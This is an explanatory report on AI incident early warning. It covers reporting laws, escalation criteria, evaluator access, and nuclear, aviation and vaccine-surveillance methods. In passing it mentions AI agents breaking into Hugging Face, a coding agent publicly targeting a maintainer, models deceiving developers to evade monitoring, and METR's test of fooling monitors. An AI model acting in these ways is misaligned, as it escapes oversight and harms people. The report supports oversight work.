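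Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, runs its own tests on AI models to find risks before something goes wrong. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It combines each model's scores for dangerous capability and safety into a risk index. According to the first report, the highest index recorded to date had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

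A "highest so far" figure can only rise or stay level, so it can't show an improvement. The results by developer are more informative. The GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout, xAI's Grok rose sharply on loss of control, and DeepSeek and two other Chinese families rose and then fell in the other three areas. The index is also not a probability, so a rise of 50 per cent doesn't mean that a disaster has become 50 per cent more likely.

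An outside tester also can't reach a model that its developer uses only internally, or see when a developer bans a suspicious account. Concordia's platform has the major advantage of not needing anyone's permission. A warning service could use it to identify which models deserve attention, but not to detect that an attack had begun.

### What developers have to report

For that, governments have started to rely on compulsory reports. In December 2026 the position is as follows.

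| Law | Who reports what | To whom | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk": serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it: serious incidents, including serious security breaches | The same | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act |
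| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred | Signed in July 2026, mostly in force from 1 January 2027 |

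The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the New York deadline, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the new office. For Illinois, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most provisions start on 1 January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. Large developers in all three states must also send regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. These summaries give the states some information about systems that no customer has seen.

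All three states also set a shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to "an authority" within 24 hours. In California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, this can be any appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The most urgent reports could therefore go to a police department that has never dealt with an AI incident, while the office that collects AI reports hears nothing that day. California's emergency office already runs a round-the-clock warning centre for other hazards, and the simplest fix would be to have developers report these incidents there.

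**What counts as an incident.** The states' definitions are much narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds, and New York's and California's lists are nearly the same:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
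- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several specified ways.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

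A warning service would surely have wanted to know within an hour that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in doesn't obviously fit any of these items. Nobody was hurt, and whether the last item applies depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and on what the test was designed to bring out.

The penalty for not reporting is small. In Illinois, the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the same limits for New York. A developer that expects a report to trigger lawsuits may find it cheaper to pay the fine than to report.

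A notification deadline that starts at discovery can limit the delay after discovery but not the delay before it. In a case involving a web portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, the access took place in June, the discovery came in August, and notification followed in September. At least 32 days therefore passed between access and discovery, and at least nine weeks between access and notification.

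Every state deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. A 72-hour rule could have shortened the wait between August and September, but even a one-hour rule would not have shortened the first gap, which came before discovery. Only better monitoring, inside the organisation or by someone outside it, can do that. The deadlines also apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition, and access to a portal that caused no death, injury or enormous damage probably would not meet it.

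In all three states, the office that receives a report may pass it on to other parts of government, but the reporting rules provide no way for it to reach a hospital, a power company or a rival developer with the same weakness. The public can't request the reports either, and CalMatters (2025) found that even the versions for California's legislators may leave out whatever a company calls a trade secret. Each state will publish anonymous totals once a year. California's first are due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These totals could help check a forecaster's record, but they will come much too late to warn anyone.

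### Putting ten incidents through the rules

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Arcadia Impact asked whether rules like these would pick up the incidents they are meant for. They wrote their own criteria, drawing on AI laws and on older schemes in health, finance and nuclear safety. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what the evidence available at the time would have justified, and changed details to see when the answer would change.

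An assessor applies the eight criteria in order, first asking whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing rules exclude its subject, such as military use. If the incident involved help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control, the assessor escalates it immediately, even if it caused no harm. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case they count as a group. The assessor then rates the type and severity of the harm on a scale of 1 to 5. Finally, the assessor asks whether several countries must act to contain the incident, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

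The case is escalated to international coordination, answered with an alert that shares information or offers help, or discarded as needing no international response.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
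| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Some 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
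| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence paid for fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

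The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear, such as the espionage. They worked less well for harm that builds up. Escalation at that gate requires level 4 in at least one category of harm, and neither the Grok images nor the distress of ChatGPT users reached it. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those scores up. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless class both as "escalate", arguing that grouping the cases raised their overall severity. That seems right, but the decision appears to have rested on the assessors' judgement, and another team might have stopped at level 3.

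The ricin case matters more for early warning. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is supposed to trigger escalation at once, but this trigger applies only after somebody has confirmed that AI was a cause, which nobody will know in the first days of a plot. With a loss this large, the cost-loss rule favours acting on a small probability, so a warning service should keep such a case open and investigate it. Gomez and colleagues built their criteria to decide when governments need to coordinate, so a warning service that adopted them would have to change when this trigger applies.

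From the exercise and from reading the laws, they identify four patterns that lead rules to miss cases.

A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon, or see a thief copy the model's weights, but have no way of knowing what happens next outside its own systems. Rules that require a report only after harm is confirmed therefore depend on something the developer can't see. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues find only one AI reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, California's clause on models that deceive their developer. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting security breaches is arguably another.

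One Grok image judged alone might rate a 2 or a 3, while millions of them together might rate a 4 or a 5. California's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and does not require adding up related ones. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

Under the EU AI Act, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. This is hard to measure because a developer would first have to list all those duties and work out what a breach of each looks like in its logs. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are easy to check but exclude almost everything smaller, although they apply to only one of the four kinds of incident in the law. The EU's finance rules instead set several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours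 of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

A warning rule designed to detect events doesn't suit a persistent condition, such as half a million distressed users a week. If the condition itself triggers the alarm, the alarm stays on permanently, and if it doesn't, the rule never applies. Gomez and colleagues suggest the method banks use to detect fraud, which is to measure the normal level and raise the alarm when it changes abnormally. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI published figures on signs of mental illness, while Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations and published figures on "disempowerment potential", so their figures can't be combined. Each company also released only a single snapshot, and an alarm needs a continuous series.

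Ten incidents can't show how often real rules fail, and all ten were already known to the public or to investigators, so the exercise leaves out incidents that no one noticed. Its account of who can see what is still useful to a warning service. For most kinds of incident, almost only the developer can see the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them. The exception is the Russian campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. Complete access to every developer's logs would not have been enough to uncover it. A warning service would need contacts among these groups as well as in the companies.

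### Access from inside

Government testers have more direct access to private AI systems than any report can provide. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Much of what the public learns from these tests is about trends across many models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes how models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to the first expert-level ones in 2025. Such trends help a warning service decide what to prepare for, but a hospital can't use them to assess the particular model it installed last week.

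METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also works with developers. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' own risk assessments, including one by Anthropic. The report also describes a test that no outsider could have run without help. A METR researcher played a misbehaving AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled existing monitors. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to get past them.

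The test results are encouraging about the models of early 2026 but less so about the monitors. The conclusion depends on models having to think in a form the developer can read. A service with this kind of access could repeat the test with each release to check whether the margin is shrinking.

Outside evaluators may soon get more permanent access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. An evaluator who works in the building, reads the internal channels and can ask an engineer why a training run stopped would learn of an incident long before a 72-hour deadline expired. How much evaluators would learn depends on terms that a promise leaves open, such as whether they may see every model or only those the company picks, and whether they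 may contact a government without the company's permission.

A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it by letting an agreement lapse, or limit it by giving testers less time or a version whose safeguards differ from those in the version it will sell. Governments can end access too. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A service that relied on voluntary or government-ordered access would need to report publicly when its access shrank. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a month without warnings meant that the service had found no risks or that it had been unable to look for them.

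Access required by law is harder to withdraw. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show it all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to take copies or notes away. The audit checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules. An annual audit would be good at finding that a developer lacks the monitoring team it claims to have, but it would not detect an attack as it happened if the auditor's visit was months away.

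The European Commission also has the stronger power to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, for instance after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. This is probably the closest the law comes to a right to inspect a model, but it requires a formal request and takes as long as an official investigation.

### How nuclear plants report

American nuclear plants also belong to companies with shareholders and confidential information, yet these companies must report problems to their regulator within hours. An operator that declares an emergency must tell state and local authorities within 15 minutes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. Less serious events must be reported within four or eight hours. For example, an operator normally has four hours to report an unplanned shutdown of a running reactor, and has eight hours to report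 the discovery that an important safety barrier is seriously degraded. The operator then submits a full written report within 60 days.

The calls go to an operations centre that the commission staffs day and night. The officer on duty can bring in specialists and keep the line to the plant open until the event ends. The commission publishes most of the notifications on its website within days. California's limit is 15 days rather than one hour, and the state will publish only anonymous totals.

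Besides relying on phone calls, the commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, normally two or more, with a legal right to enter without delay. It recovers their cost from the industry through fees, and the inspectors move on after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI evaluator embedded on those terms would be much harder to remove than one who is there by invitation.

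AI most lacks an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for scoring near misses. Since 1979, the commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has calculated how close these events came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts start from what actually failed and multiply the chances that the remaining protections would have failed too. If a storm cut off a plant's outside electricity while one of its two emergency generators was under repair, for example, they would include the chance that the second generator would also have failed.

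| What would still have had to go wrong | Chance |
|---|---|
| The other generator fails | 1 in 50 |
| The backup cooling, which runs without that generator, fails | 1 in 20 |
| The staff do not restore power in time | 1 in 5 |
| All three, leading to core damage | 1 in 5,000 |

The programme counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000, so this storm would be a precursor but not a significant one. The score puts a failed pump in Ohio and a storm in Florida on the same scale. Adding up a year's scores shows whether the industry as a whole is getting closer to an accident, even when none has happened.

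The system has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The programme later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, one of its highest scores ever. The damage had been growing for years even though the plant had resident inspectors. The deadlines, which are set in hours, did not help because they start only once somebody has noticed a problem.

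An AI warning service could copy the deadlines, the staffed centre and the resident inspectors fairly directly. Copying the scores would be harder. Nuclear analysts have a detailed model of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. To score an AI agent's escape from its test environment, somebody would need to estimate the chance that the monitors miss it, that it finds usable passwords, and that nobody shuts it down in time. METR's test provides some evidence about the first of these, but one person's success against one set of monitors isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. The protections may also fail together, as the two checks on an alarm can, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would then make a near miss look much safer than it was.

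Even a rough score would be useful. To produce it, the analysts would have to write down which protections had worked and which had merely not been needed, and a service could compare their estimates with later events.

### What pilots tell NASA

The nuclear rules apply to companies, but aviation also has a reporting system for individuals, who often know about a mistake before their employer does. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report this to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, funds the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards that need urgent attention, and add the report to a public database.

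In return the pilot gets limited immunity. If the regulator finds out about the violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that the pilot

- reported within ten days,
- did not break the rule deliberately,
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and
- has had no violation on record in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim find that it revealed hazards that no other source had.

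NASA's voluntary incident-reporting system for aviation may be hard to copy for AI. A similar American system for railway staff, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies, and some of those left because they thought it wasn't working. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions helped to run another of aviation's voluntary programmes, but AI developers' staff have hardly any. Unlike an aviation incident, an AI incident may also involve several industries, such as when a clinic uses a product that a software firm built on a developer's model.

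Those doubts apply mainly to a system that companies have to join. An engineer who watched an agent get past a filter can report it to a neutral office without the employer's agreement, so long as the law protects the engineer. The state laws provide some of that protection. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities, and large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's reporting duties are legally binding, so employees who disclose that their company has broken them are also protected.

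Whistleblowing, though, means accusing someone, and most near misses involve no wrongdoing. A filter may have failed once while a colleague happened to be watching, and few people will risk their career to report that. Wei and Heim point out that a single system can rarely be used both to punish and to learn, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting. A warning service would do better to leave fines to the regulators and give people who report a legal guarantee that it won't pass on their names.

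### Trade secrets and too many reports

Developers object that reports could reveal trade secrets, and the concern has some merit. A description of how an agent escaped may show competitors how the developer built the agent, and may show attackers how to repeat the escape. Wei and Heim accept that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks.

Under the state laws, an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain words, and whether it involved internal use, so a developer doesn't have to disclose its weights or training methods. Officials must limit access to reports on internal use and withhold them from freedom-of-information requests. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), developers that black out parts of the documents they publish must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full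 text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the removed material was really secret.

If anything, the laws protect secrecy too well. A service could tell hospitals to disconnect a product without explaining how the attack on it works. But an anonymized annual total gives other developers almost no information they could use to fix their own systems. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also decide that even a vague description would identify the company, and leave it out.

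Fear of lawsuits may deter more reports than fear of competitors. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. Wei and Heim also warn that firms which expect to be sued sometimes keep fewer records, so a badly designed reporting duty can leave less to find. A reasonable compromise would stop courts from using a report against the developer that filed it but let them use all other evidence, so that victims could still sue and the developer would gain nothing by not reporting.

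The other common objection is that a low threshold would bring in too many trivial reports. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, an AI service that heard of 10 harmful events a year would receive about 3,000 near misses, or eight a day, which two analysts could read. If it heard of 1,000 harmful events, it would receive more than 800 near misses a day. It would then need software to sort them and would have to accept some sorting errors.

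High or vague reporting thresholds also have drawbacks, because companies use them to withhold information. American carmakers avoided giving documents to the road safety regulator by denying that a fault was a defect or that it affected safety, and in one case later recalled cars for that same fault. Some states once exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

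Most industries have settled on two reporting channels. Companies must report a short list of serious events quickly, with the option to correct the first report later, and reporting anything else is voluntary. The state laws provide the compulsory channel, including the right to amend a report. New York could expand it, since *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the new office add reporting requirements, such as information gathered after an incident.

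Duplicate reports may be a bigger nuisance than trivial ones. In the United States, 22 federal agencies together impose at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, and an AI developer may soon have to report a single serious incident to the EU, California, New York and Illinois on different deadlines. All three state laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if the federal government adopts one. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law doesn't require a copy, so the state's emergency office could stop receiving the reports.

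## How can risk be measured when the system changes with each release?

A warning service that received every incident report, along with usage figures for each model, could calculate a normal rate, such as two stolen passwords per 10 million agent sessions, and issue a warning when the rate rose. But the old rate may no longer apply once the developer gives the model a new tool. The service knows least about a release in its first days, when a new fault starts to do harm.

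Vaccine safety officials face this problem every autumn, because each season's influenza vaccine is like a new release of an AI system. It often contains different virus strains from the year before, to match the viruses that experts expect to circulate. Li, Stewart and colleagues note in *Post licensure surveillance of influenza vaccines in the Vaccine Safety Datalink* that the way doctors give the vaccine also changes, which may bring new risks.

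### A new flu vaccine every year

Vaccine trials involve too few people to reveal rare side effects, so monitoring has to continue after approval. In the United States, anyone can report a suspected side effect to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, explains that VAERS usually can't turn its reports into rates because it has no count of the people vaccinated. The number of reports also rises and falls with media attention. The AI incident databases have both weaknesses.

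Such reports can still be enough to justify a first response. By July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of blocked bowels in infants who had received the first rotavirus vaccine. Officials recommended postponing further doses while they investigated, and studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then showed that the vaccine increased the risk.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and nine healthcare organisations, supplies the missing count. Together, the organisations had more than eight million patients in 2010. Their records show who had which vaccine on which day and who later saw a doctor. For the flu seasons of 2013–14 and 2014–15, Li and colleagues received new data from six of the organisations every week and checked for seven conditions they had chosen in advance, including seizures with fever and Bell's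 palsy, a paralysis of the face.

The vaccine researchers made two comparisons for each condition. The first compared the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected from earlier seasons. The second compared the same people at different times, for example by comparing the day of vaccination and the day after with a week later in the month. The first uses more data and can detect rarer conditions. Differences in age or health between this year's patients and last year's cannot distort the second, because it compares each patient only with himself or herself. An AI service could likewise compare a release with its predecessors, and compare the same customers before and after an update.

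Data from recent weeks always understate the risk, because some patients have not fallen ill yet and some hospitals have not sent their records. Li and colleagues reduced the expected number of cases to allow for this. A service that forecasts AI risks would need a similar correction, since weeks can pass before anyone discovers an intrusion.

### Why weekly checks need a stricter threshold

If a single test of a harmless vaccine has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, repeating it 20 times as the data build up raises that chance to about 25 per cent. The number of cases varies around its average by chance, and each extra test is another opportunity to mistake a random rise for harm.

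The Datalink's solution is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out in detail. Let μ be the number of cases that analysts would expect by now if the vaccine were harmless, and c the number they have seen. When c is larger than μ, the test calculates

score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ),

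where ln is the natural logarithm. The score measures how much better a raised risk explains the data than a normal one. A score of 3, for instance, means that the data are about 20 times as likely under the raised risk that fits them best.

Analysts decide beforehand how long to go on, measured in expected cases. For a watch that ends at 20 expected cases, the threshold is 3.63, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the whole watch at 5 per cent. For a single test, it would be about 1.35. Here is what that means at the moment when analysts expect five cases:

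| Cases seen | Score | Alarm in a single test? | Alarm in continuous monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | No | No |
| 10 | 1.9 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 3.5 | Yes | No |
| 13 | 4.4 | Yes | Yes |

So the freedom to look at any time costs three extra cases. In return, the analysts may have found a serious problem months earlier.

Under this rule, a single case can set off the alarm if it occurs when analysts expect fewer than about 0.01 cases. Kulldorff and Silva therefore tried requiring a minimum number of cases. With a minimum of three, one or two chance cases can no longer cause a false alarm, so the threshold can fall to 3.29 without raising the overall false-alarm rate. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the test then detects this 94 per cent of the time instead of 92, and slightly sooner. Kulldorff and Silva consider a minimum of three to six reasonable.

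The table gives their results for a minimum of three cases, assuming one case a month is normal and monitoring lasts up to 20 months.

| True risk compared with normal | Chance of detecting it | Average wait when it is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 49% | 8.7 months |
| 2 times | 94% | 6.6 months |
| 3 times | Almost 100% | 2.5 months |
| 10 times | Almost 100% | 10 days |

For a frontier model that changes every few weeks, only the last row is much use. In the other rows, the developer would have replaced the release several times before the test detected a doubled risk. The wait depends on how often events normally occur. If one attempted fraud an hour is normal, the test detects a doubling in about seven hours. An AI service could therefore monitor common, minor events closely but would need other methods for rare, serious ones. In a separate comparison, Silva and Kulldorff conclude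 that a monitoring system should get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

### The seizures of 2010

In the southern autumn of 2010, young children in Australia had fevers and seizures after receiving a flu vaccine called Fluvax. Doctors raised the alarm on 12 April, and Australia suspended flu vaccinations for children on 23 April. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination*, a study from the state of Victoria, later applied a simple statistical test that compares fever's share of the reports about flu vaccines with its share of the reports about other vaccines. The study found that the ratio of these shares had passed 2 by 28 March, 15 days before the doctors' alert and 26 days before the suspension. An analyst at the time might have needed longer, because the test was done in hindsight by people who knew what to look for.

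Five years later, specialists still disagreed about what had caused the severe febrile reactions. The manufacturer's researchers pointed to the year's new virus strains combined with other features of the vaccine, while Li-Kim-Moy and Booy (2015), in *The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions*, thought the manufacturing process mattered most. Australian officials had acted without settling the question. An AI early-warning service that waited to understand why a model misbehaved before issuing a warning could also wait years.

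The Australian news led American officials to watch more closely that winter. According to CIDRAP's *Reports detail risk of seizures in kids after flu vaccination* (2012), the number of seizure reports in VAERS passed a threshold set in advance by officials on 23 November 2010, and by 10 December they had confirmed 43 cases in children under two, all of whom recovered. *Signal identification and evaluation for risk of febrile seizures in children* (Tse, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) then used Datalink data on 206,174 children to calculate the rates.

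The flu vaccine alone multiplied the rate of seizures by 2.4 on the day of the injection and the day after. A new vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria multiplied it by 2.5. Children who got both at the same visit had seizures at 5.9 times the usual rate, close to 2.4 × 2.5. At the most vulnerable age, 16 months, the combination caused about 45 extra seizures per 100,000 doses. Officials kept the vaccination schedule and told doctors and parents about the risk.

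A team that monitored only the flu vaccine would have blamed it for part of the other vaccine's effect. The same problem arises with AI products because a developer can launch a new model and a new tool in the same week. If the model doubles the chance of an accident and the tool triples it, users who have both may face six times the risk. The average across all users won't show this if few of them have the tool.

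The later seasons also show why each release needs its own check. According to CIDRAP, neither the vaccine's formula nor the seizure reports changed in 2011–12. Li and colleagues write that the Datalink found no association with seizures in 2012–13, when the strains changed.

In December 2014, the two kinds of comparison gave different results. Li and colleagues compared the same children at different times and counted five seizures in the two days after vaccination, a daily rate 17.5 times that of a later seven-day period, which had one. The comparison with earlier seasons showed nothing unusual, probably in part because those seasons included 2010–11 and 2011–12, so the "normal" rate already contained seizures that the vaccine had caused. An AI service would likewise treat a fault as normal if its baseline included a faulty release. It could use the lowest of the recent rates instead, but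 it would then raise more false alarms.

Two other signals that autumn turned out to be false. Five cases of Bell's palsy appeared after 23,271 doses of one vaccine, about 11 times the expected number. When staff read the patients' files, they found only one genuine new case. Two cases had begun before the vaccination, one patient had a history of the condition, and a clerk had entered the wrong code for the fifth. A signal of brain inflammation, based on 17 cases when 7.8 were expected, shrank to one case after the same kind of review. The statistical method had worked correctly on bad data, and reading the 22 files was a better remedy than any stricter threshold would have been.

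### Testing reports when nobody knows the rate

An AI service may have to work with incident reports alone, at least at first. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to run a sequential test on such reports by comparing a release's share of reports with its share of use. If a release handles 10 per cent of conversations but accounts for half of the incident reports, it probably has a problem, even though nobody knows what fraction of incidents people report.

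Users of one release might report harms more readily than users of another, so the test flags a group only if its share of the reports is at least β times its share of the users. If no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, and one group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users, that group's true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

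One version of the test works like a series of bets. If β is 2, the release with 10 per cent of conversations may account for up to 20 per cent of reports without being flagged. The analyst starts with £1 and bets that each report will concern this release. A report that does concern it multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the release accounts for exactly 20 per cent of reports, the bets are fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1 in 100, so if the money reaches £100, the analyst has good reason to think the release is over the limit. If the release accounts for half of the reports, reaching £100 takes about 25 reports.

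A service that watched ten releases in this way would have at most a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any of them, however long it ran. To watch 1,000 combinations of release and tool with the same guarantee, it would have to raise the target from £100 to £10,000. Because the money grows by multiplication, the wait would only double, to about 50 reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes a more lenient correction, which limits the proportion of false findings among all findings, also called the false-alarm ratio. This correction suits a service that has the capacity to investigate a few false leads.

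Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. In real time, that flag would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before systematic studies identified young men as the worst-affected group.

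The test was easier because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, though they suggest that the case studies of early 2021 would have drawn an administrator's attention to it. They have also tested the method on mortgage decisions, but not on AI incidents. It needs many reports about one system, each with enough detail to assign it to a group, and the catalogues of AI accidents don't provide that. A flag should trigger an investigation rather than a shutdown, because a news story that prompted one product's users to complain would look much like a faulty release.

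### What no events can tell you

For the worst events, there may be no reports to test. If a release has had 10 million conversations without helping anyone make a weapon, its risk is low but not necessarily zero. After n conversations without an event, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

The rule gives the highest rate p that is still plausible after a clean record. The chance of no events in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3, so any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time.

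| Conversations without an event | Highest plausible rate | Events this could mean in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

A test that finds no events in 10 million conversations is far larger than most safety tests, but there could still be 300 events in the first billion. That figure is a worst case, not a forecast, and the true number may well be zero. This is why a gradual rollout makes sense. At that worst-case rate, the next 10 million conversations would bring about three events, whereas a jump to a billion might bring hundreds before anybody could react.

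The rule assumes that the monitor would have detected every event. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10 million. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble future ones. Ten million conversations from one company's customer-service desk mostly test the same use repeatedly, and they hardly count as evidence about biology students or hackers.

### Borrowing evidence from earlier releases

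Partial pooling uses data from earlier releases to estimate the risk of a new one, and gives that data more weight the more similar the earlier releases' results were. It is a compromise between the rule of three and treating all releases as one system. The rule of three leaves out the earlier data, which seems wasteful if the new release is nearly the same. Treating all releases as one system is just as bad because it ignores the changes between them.

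Suppose earlier releases averaged two events per 10 million conversations, and the new one has had six in its first 10 million. If the earlier rates were similar, the service can count its past data as, say, 50 million conversations with 10 events. Adding the new data gives 16 events in 60 million conversations, or 2.7 per 10 million. If the earlier rates varied widely, the past data might count as only 5 million conversations with one event, giving an estimate of 7 events in 15 million, or 4.7 per 10 million.

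| How earlier releases behaved | Estimate after 6 events in 10 million | Estimate after none in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Much alike (most between 1 and 3.4 per 10 million) | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Very different (most between 0.05 and 7.4) | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Ignored | 6 | 0 |

When releases are alike, luck probably explains why one has six events and another has none, so the estimate for each stays near the average. This keeps the service from overreacting to small numbers and gives it a sensible estimate on a new release's first day, before the release has its own record.

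Pooling data across releases is misleading when the new release differs in kind. Suppose a developer lets a chatbot run code for the first time, and the true rate rises from 2 to 20 events per 10 million conversations. The first million conversations bring two events, so the release's own data give the correct rate. Pooling them with data from consistent earlier releases gives 12 events in 51 million conversations, or 2.4 per 10 million, which is barely above the old rate. The more uniform the past releases were, the longer the pooled estimate stays too low.

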